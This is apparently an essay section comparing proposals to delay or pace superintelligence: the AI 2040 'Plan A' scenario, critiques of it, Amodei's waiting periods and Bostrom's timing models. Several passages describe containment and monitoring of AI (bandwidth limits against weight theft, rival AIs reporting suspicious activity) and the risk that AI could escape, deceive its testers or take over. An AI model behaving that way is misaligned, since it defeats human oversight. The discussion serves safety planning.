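The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 with the subtitle "Plan A". It tells its story year by year, as *AI 2027* did, but as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Under Plan A, the United States and China delay it until 2040. The scenario assumes that the US government makes good choices and that every other country behaves as it really would. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains the main steps:

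1. In the late 2020s, the United States proposes joint regulation. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie.
2. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. The planners estimate that they could find 98.5% of them.
3. Nearly all chips go to data centres that both countries can inspect. Companies publish their algorithms, and governments can ban the dangerous ones.
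4. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable AI under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate.
5. In the mid-2030s, they pause at about the level of the best human minds and use millions to billions of these AIs for alignment research and other problems.
6. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. The AIs then develop superintelligence.

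The pause is meant to give researchers time to work with AI that is capable enough to do alignment research but weak enough to contain. Data centres would have so little outgoing bandwidth that copying out a model's weights, the numbers that define it, would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor everything the models did and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers would also create misaligned AIs under tight security to see what they could do. These measures could not contain a superintelligence, so alignment research has to succeed before anyone builds one. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, add that the time would help people share AI's benefits and prevent a small group from gaining unprecedented power.

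About half of the delay comes before AI reaches the level of the best humans, and half after. The scenario's forecast is that, without the deal, superintelligence would arrive only two months after AI that beats top experts. Under Plan A, this gap grows to about five years.

The planners don't recommend a much longer delay, because the agreement might not last. For example, Russia suspended New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might also reach superintelligence on its own after somewhat more than a decade. During the delay, better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI cheaper to train. The world would also remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics that aligned AI might help prevent.

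The planners have some sympathy for a complete stop, which they call Plan S. They think it is the better choice for someone who expects the agreement to last and doubts that more capable AI would help much with safety. But they think even a well-run stop could collapse within about a decade and restart the race.

### The dry tinder problem

Plan A holds back software while countries keep building chips. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. The plan's figures imply that computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. The planners estimate that each tenfold increase makes a software explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if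 it broke down in 2040. Cheaters could also immediately switch to published algorithms that governments had banned.

The planners propose "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's data centres. The chips would also stop working without regular coded messages from the rival country.

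Davidson doubts that this would work. Detecting a violation could take days, and by then the explosion might be over or the cheater might have copied its models elsewhere. His greatest concern is whether leaders would carry out the threat. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which works when neither side strikes, this threat works only if a government is willing to strike first and lose its own data centres in return. To stop the cheater from quickly rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI make the decision. That would prevent hesitation, but it would mean trusting AI with an act of war before anyone had finished the alignment research.

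Thomas Larsen, one of the planners, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if verification and the threat of destruction are both reliable, and if rapid growth in compute has large benefits. The acceptable chance of a breakdown depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Suppose the risk of AI takeover is 10% if the deal holds and 60% if it breaks down. Someone who puts the risk without a deal at 40% should support the deal unless the chance of a breakdown is above 60%, while someone who puts that risk at 15% should oppose the deal once the chance of a breakdown passes 10%. Plan A therefore makes more sense for people who already expect a short and dangerous transition than for those who expect scarce compute to make it long.

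Davidson leans towards stopping the growth in chips and letting AI improve slowly through software instead. The drawbacks are that large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones whose reasoning is hidden, and that algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips. A strong reason to limit chips first is that governments could add more later if the software route looked unsafe, but would find it very hard to destroy chips that people already depended on. Limiting chips would also keep China from nearly catching up with the United States in computing power, as it does under Plan A. Davidson worries that catching up would put China in a stronger position if the deal failed.

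Other critics focus on politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to monitor chips but has no procedure for making joint decisions. The planners replied that openness and the threat of destruction would improve on the status quo even if governments had to settle everything else case by case. That may be true, but two rivals that must keep agreeing on how fast to raise a ceiling will need a way to settle disputes. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that a US government alarmed enough to sign the deal might simply take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario does not consider.

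### Amodei's waiting periods

Amodei wants to slow AI development without halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because AI has great benefits, authoritarian states must not build it first, and he believes people can build it safely. His proposed law has five elements, including a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. A regulator could lengthen the wait substantially.

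The other elements are risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and capability thresholds. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the thresholds would block training or deployment when safety and security had not kept up.

Anthropic is starting with a voluntary 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the company has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

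Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if AI needs six more generations to escape human control, the 14-day wait for each one adds only 84 days. He considers this hopelessly inadequate and thinks Anthropic should stop, whatever its competitors do. The table extends his calculation to the waits Amodei wants in law.

| Generations | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
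|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 weeks | 4 months | 6 months |
| 6 | 12 weeks | 12 months | 18 months |
| 10 | 20 weeks | 20 months | 30 months |

If each generation needs a full training run, a six-month transition can fit about two, so the legal wait could extend it to ten or twelve months. With six generations, the wait would add a year to a year and a half, enough to turn many short transitions into medium ones.

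These figures are upper limits, because companies could keep using their previous model during the wait. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait delays progress by 45 days, and every figure in the table falls by half. If the new model would have made research four times as fast, the wait delays progress by about 68 days. The rule therefore slows progress most when each generation is a large improvement, which is also when extra time is most needed. It has less effect if part of the wait overlaps with a training run already under way. Companies could avoid the rule by training many slightly better models, unless regulators compared each new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

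American companies can't wait indefinitely if China doesn't slow down. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of their Chinese competitors. A six-month lead would be gone after two 90-day waits if each delayed American progress by the full 90 days, or after four if each delayed it by 45 days. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers learned much of what they know from American models, because slower American progress would then slow them too.

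### The employees' letter and regulatory capture

Many people inside the AI companies want at least the option of slowing down. In July 2026, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter warning that AI could improve too quickly for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to back international work on technology and rules for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

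The letter argues that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing such tools without waiting for the government. The letter does not commit anyone to slowing down or recommend a speed. The support of so many insiders is good evidence that they take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that their employers would accept a costly delay.

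Critics suspect the companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that Anthropic has faced this accusation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race while calling for everyone to slow down. A wait that applied equally to every company could help the leader stay ahead.

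Parts of Amodei's proposal count against this suspicion. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden small newcomers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stronger laws in most areas and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Companies that want protection from regulation usually ask for the opposite. But Hashim's criticism of Anthropic's earlier draft bill shows why legislators should judge a law by its text rather than by its sponsor's essays. Legislators can also reduce the danger by letting an independent regulator set the length of the wait.

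### The overhang argument

A delay can make the later transition faster if it leaves an overhang of unused chips and ideas. For this reason, Altman argued in 2023 for an early start, when chips would still be scarce and AI would have to improve gradually as companies bought more of them.

Supporters add that time during the transition is more useful than time before it, because researchers can then study powerful systems and governments can respond to problems they can see. They also expected the few leading companies of the time, nearly all of them Western, to coordinate more easily than a larger group would later. On this view, reaching the transition sooner can be worthwhile if that makes it last longer.

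The build-up of chips has weakened this case, because starting soon no longer means starting with few chips. If a leading developer's compute has grown 2.6-fold a year since early 2023, the rate Kwa projects until 2029, it is now close to forty times as large as it was then. Rapid progress in AI probably encouraged much of the investment in chips, so an early start helped create the stock of chips that it was supposed to avoid. If full automation comes in 2027, companies will have enough chips to run millions of AI researchers.

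The warning about delay still holds, because any pause that lets chips accumulate makes the transition faster. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year, and each tenfold increase makes a software explosion five times as fast, so one year of delay roughly halves the length of the transition. The table assumes that software progress stops for that year and ignores chips added during the transition.

| Transition without a delay | After a one-year delay | Months of transition lost | The delay does harm if a month of transition is worth more than |
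|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 | 4 earlier months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 | 2 earlier months |
| 24 months | 12 months | 12 | 1 earlier month |

An early delay is therefore easiest to justify if the transition would otherwise be very short. Safety researchers would then gain twelve months before the transition and lose three months during it. If the transition would otherwise last two years, they would gain twelve months and lose twelve, and the months they lose would be the more useful ones if Cotton-Barratt and Ord are right about near-sightedness. An agreement that also stopped the growth in chips would avoid most of this loss, although unused ideas could still build up.

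### Bostrom's model of optimal timing

Delay also harms people who would die before superintelligence could help them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and at that rate about 620 million would die during a ten-year delay. Bostrom asks what would be best for people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

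In the simplest version, people can either launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, they live another 40 years on average. If the launch goes well, medicine reduces everyone's annual risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they live about 1,400 more years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a risk of disaster x, launching gives them an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 more years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%.

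This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would fall to 33%. The calculation also counts every year of life equally, although most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. And it compares launching now only with never launching, but people could also wait until AI was safer.

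Bostrom's next model includes the option to delay launch. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk from AI, but people keep dying of other causes. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would save fewer years of life than people would lose to the delay.

The table applies a simple version of this model to an initial AI risk of 50%. The fourth column shows how the answer changes if only humanity's survival counts and other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. Both percentages are invented.

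| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best wait for people alive today | AI risk at launch | Best wait if only humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% | 3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 8 years |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% | 21 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 38 years |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 64 years |
| 3% | 4.4 years | 44% | 90 years |
| 2% | None | 50% | 117 years |

For people alive today, an early launch is favoured when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. If the risk falls by 90% a year, researchers remove most of it within two years and there is little reason to wait longer. If it falls by only 2% a year, more people die during the wait than the added safety saves. The longest waits are justified at rates between these extremes. But launching early because safety progress is slow means accepting a very high risk of killing everyone, and many people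 would reject that risk even if an early launch increased their own life expectancy.

Bostrom finds that the best wait before launching superintelligence is longer if people care less about the distant future or gain less from each extra year of life, and shorter if superintelligence also makes life much better. People who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than those who are young and comfortable.

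The harm from delay also depends on what weaker AI can do for medicine. Astral Codex Ten expects the human-level AI in Plan A to produce cancer cures by 2035. If it does, many people would benefit without superintelligence. Bostrom is more doubtful, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. But he agrees that if people could foresee a large fall in death rates, it might make sense to wait much longer, perhaps 50 years.

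### Counting future generations

Someone who gives future generations equal weight can justify a far longer delay. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay loses one billionth of that future, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million years of it. The 620 million deaths during a ten-year delay would still matter, but they would be few compared with the lives that might follow.

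Even on this view, waiting forever would be wrong, because war, pandemics or other disasters could end humanity first. The higher those risks are, the shorter the waits in the table's last column become. These waits also depend on the assumptions that safety research keeps progressing at the same rate for decades and that governments can enforce the delay throughout. If an agreement would probably collapse after 15 years, a plan to wait 64 years is unrealistic.

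The choice between these views therefore matters most when governments can sustain a long halt and safety progress is slow. Both views often support a delay of a few months or years, unless the risk is already low or researchers can hardly reduce it. MacAskill and Taylor's argument is another reason for caution, since an early launch might extend people's lives but leave them under a dictator.

### When to pause

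Bostrom thinks the most valuable time to pause is probably just before deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Until AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what it will be like, but once it exists they can test it directly and use it to help with their research. He expects very rapid safety progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that. In many versions of his model, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and in some it is worth reaching AGI sooner and pausing then.

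He also models safety tests during the pause. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. This works only if the tests are informative and the people in charge are willing to act on the results. A company with impatient investors and a competitor three months behind may be unwilling to delay a launch because of failed tests.

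Pausing late works only if developers can safely keep such a system in the laboratory. If it could escape, deceive the people testing it or fall into a rival's hands, the pause has to start earlier. Scher and colleagues want to halt before anyone trains AI that can replace AI researchers, and in the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the best point to start is the Automated Coder. If developers can't yet show that they can contain an AI that can automate their research, an early pause is safer, even though researchers will learn less from each month of it.

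A long pause close to superintelligence has dangers of its own. Companies or officials would control extremely capable AI for years and might use it to seize power. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around that time, they are more likely to rise than fall, because nearly finished AGI could help people build weapons or increase the danger of war. "Building institutions and laws that can act in time" describes how people could also gradually lose influence during a long transition. These dangers are a reason to agree in advance on who controls the AI during a pause, what work the AI may do, and which test results or votes would end or extend the pause.

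Governments need to decide which tools for delaying AI to develop sooner than they need to decide how long the delay should be. Before they know how fast AI will improve, they can develop verification, limit the build-up of chips and give regulators the power to impose waiting periods. If the transition looks likely to take six months without intervention, even a 90-day wait after each new model could nearly double it. If it looks likely to take ten years, governments can leave most of these powers unused.
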